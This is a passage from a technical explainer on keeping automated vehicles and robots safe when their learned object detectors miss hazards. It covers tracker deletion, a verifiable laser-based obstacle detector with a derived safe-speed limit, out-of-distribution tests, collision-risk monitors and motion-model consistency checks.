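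The filter can never safely delete a previously detected pedestrian just because later images seem empty, since the detector may have missed the pedestrian. After 10 seconds, the pedestrian could be up to 15 metres from the last known position in any direction, so the filter would have to keep the vehicle away from that whole area.

Practical trackers therefore delete objects after a number of misses, so the proof no longer holds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped one. Its tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the stopped car in one image in three at random, nine misses in a row would occur about once in 20,000 sequences of nine images. But an unusual vehicle or strong glare can cause a miss in every image, so the real risk could be much higher.

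KNOWS keeps using an object's last known position while the arm blocks the camera's view, which is correct only if the object stays still. Fulton and colleagues list object permanence, the rule that things do not vanish when out of sight, among the properties they would like to verify for vision systems.

Knowing the exact number of hazards also helps, because a wrong total can reveal both misses and phantoms. VSRL assumes only an upper limit on the number of objects, which can reveal phantoms but not misses. If a fenced work area contains three hazards and the detector lists two, the robot can brake immediately. The safety proof then holds again, provided the count is right, braking is safe and no phantom takes the place of the missing hazard. If the detector misses one hazard but mistakes a stain on the floor for another, the total is still three. On a public road, nobody knows the number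 of hazards in advance.

### A second sensor with checkable detection

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) first set out the conditions under which the laser-based program in Perception Simplex must detect an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues then built a complete braking system around that program.

The scanner sends out a vertical column of beams, and the program calculates the slope between each pair of neighbouring points where the beams land. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the program marks an obstacle.

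Suppose two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the surface has some slope s, and the line between the two points on the surface has a slope of 90°. The slope therefore changes first by s and then by 90° − s. At least one of these changes is 45° or more, so the program must mark the obstacle.

The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to catch two of them further away. Engineers can calculate the greatest distance at which the program is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. If D is that distance minus a safety margin, a is the braking deceleration and L is the longest delay before braking, the highest safe speed is

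$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

In the simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 metres high. With a distance D of about 21 metres, a deceleration a of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay L of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. However, they measured worst-case delays of 38 milliseconds for detection and 10 milliseconds for the decision to brake. Together these make L 0.048 seconds, which lowers the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

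The theorem covers stationary obstacles that the learned detector misses. It also requires three conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range returns a usable signal. Very transparent, reflective or absorbent surfaces can break this condition, and so can bad weather. Haze cuts the range to about a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.
- The obstacle is wide enough for the beams not to pass on either side. With one of the scanners studied, this means 17 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres.
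- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues checked the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the program had split into several boxes, and concluded that the program had missed no obstacles.

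In simulated driving, the obstacle was deleted from the learned detector's output. At starting speeds below the limit, the car had the same results as one that braked from the start. Above the limit, it had more collisions than that car.

The same approach could restore a safety filter's proof, because engineers can check an obstacle's height and the state of the air, but not whether a neural network will recognise the obstacle. Engineers would add every laser detection to the controller monitor's list. The program does not classify objects, so the monitor would have to assume that each one can move. In the example, the bollard would then have to be 10.5 metres away for coasting, instead of 7.5. The analysis leaves out later steps that group points and remove noise, so a complete proof would have to cover those too. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical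 Landing* (2023) adapts the method to air taxis.

A second system without such an analysis can still prevent many collisions. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a backup brake in simulation. When the car in front braked, the system missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, although this test assumed stable tracking. In other trials, it missed 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions and braked unnecessarily in 1.1% of 71,497 harmless cases. The system waits for several consecutive scans to agree, which reduces false alarms but makes it more likely to miss a sudden hazard.

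### Testing for unfamiliar images

Another defence is to stop trusting the detector when an image differs too much from its training images. A typical test scores each image, for example by the distance between the network's internal values for that image and those for familiar images. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system takes the fallback action whenever the score exceeds it. If 1% of familiar images exceed the threshold, a camera that takes ten images per second causes a false alarm about every ten seconds.

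The test relies on the detector failing mainly on images that look unusual as a whole. A dark warehouse might trigger the test, but a distant pedestrian on an ordinary street covers only a few pixels and may hardly change the test's score. Engineers also can't measure how many failures the test will catch in conditions they have never recorded. The test therefore lowers the failure rate but doesn't restore a proof of safety.

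Related monitors try to predict collisions directly. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tests one at a threshold that flags 10% of harmless cases. For one driving system, the monitor caught only 12.5% of the collisions with objects that the system had missed.

### Checking the list against the motion model

The filter can also check whether each new list of objects could have followed from the last one under the motion model. If the detector lists the pedestrian at 13.75 metres and half a second later lists only the bollard, the change is impossible under the model, because a pedestrian can't disappear. The vehicle can then brake at once, while the gap is still at least 10 metres and it needs 6.75 metres to stop.

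This restores the proof for hazards that the detector has already found, if the filter responds to every disappearance and full braking is safe. But a pedestrian may leave the image or step behind a parked van. The model has to permit such disappearances, so the check can't distinguish them from misses at the same places. A detector that often misses objects would also make the vehicle brake constantly.

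The check does not protect against a hazard the detector has never found, because two empty object lists in a row fit the model. If the pedestrian first appears on the list at 6.25 metres, the filter detects the sudden appearance, but full braking may no longer prevent a collision.

Fulton and colleagues argue that autonomous systems should check their modelling assumptions continually, and they ask what a system should do when a check fails. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 filter received exact positions and let the agent try any action after a failed check. When positions come from a camera, a failed check may mean that the detector has just lost a hazard, in which case letting the agent choose freely would be more dangerous than braking.
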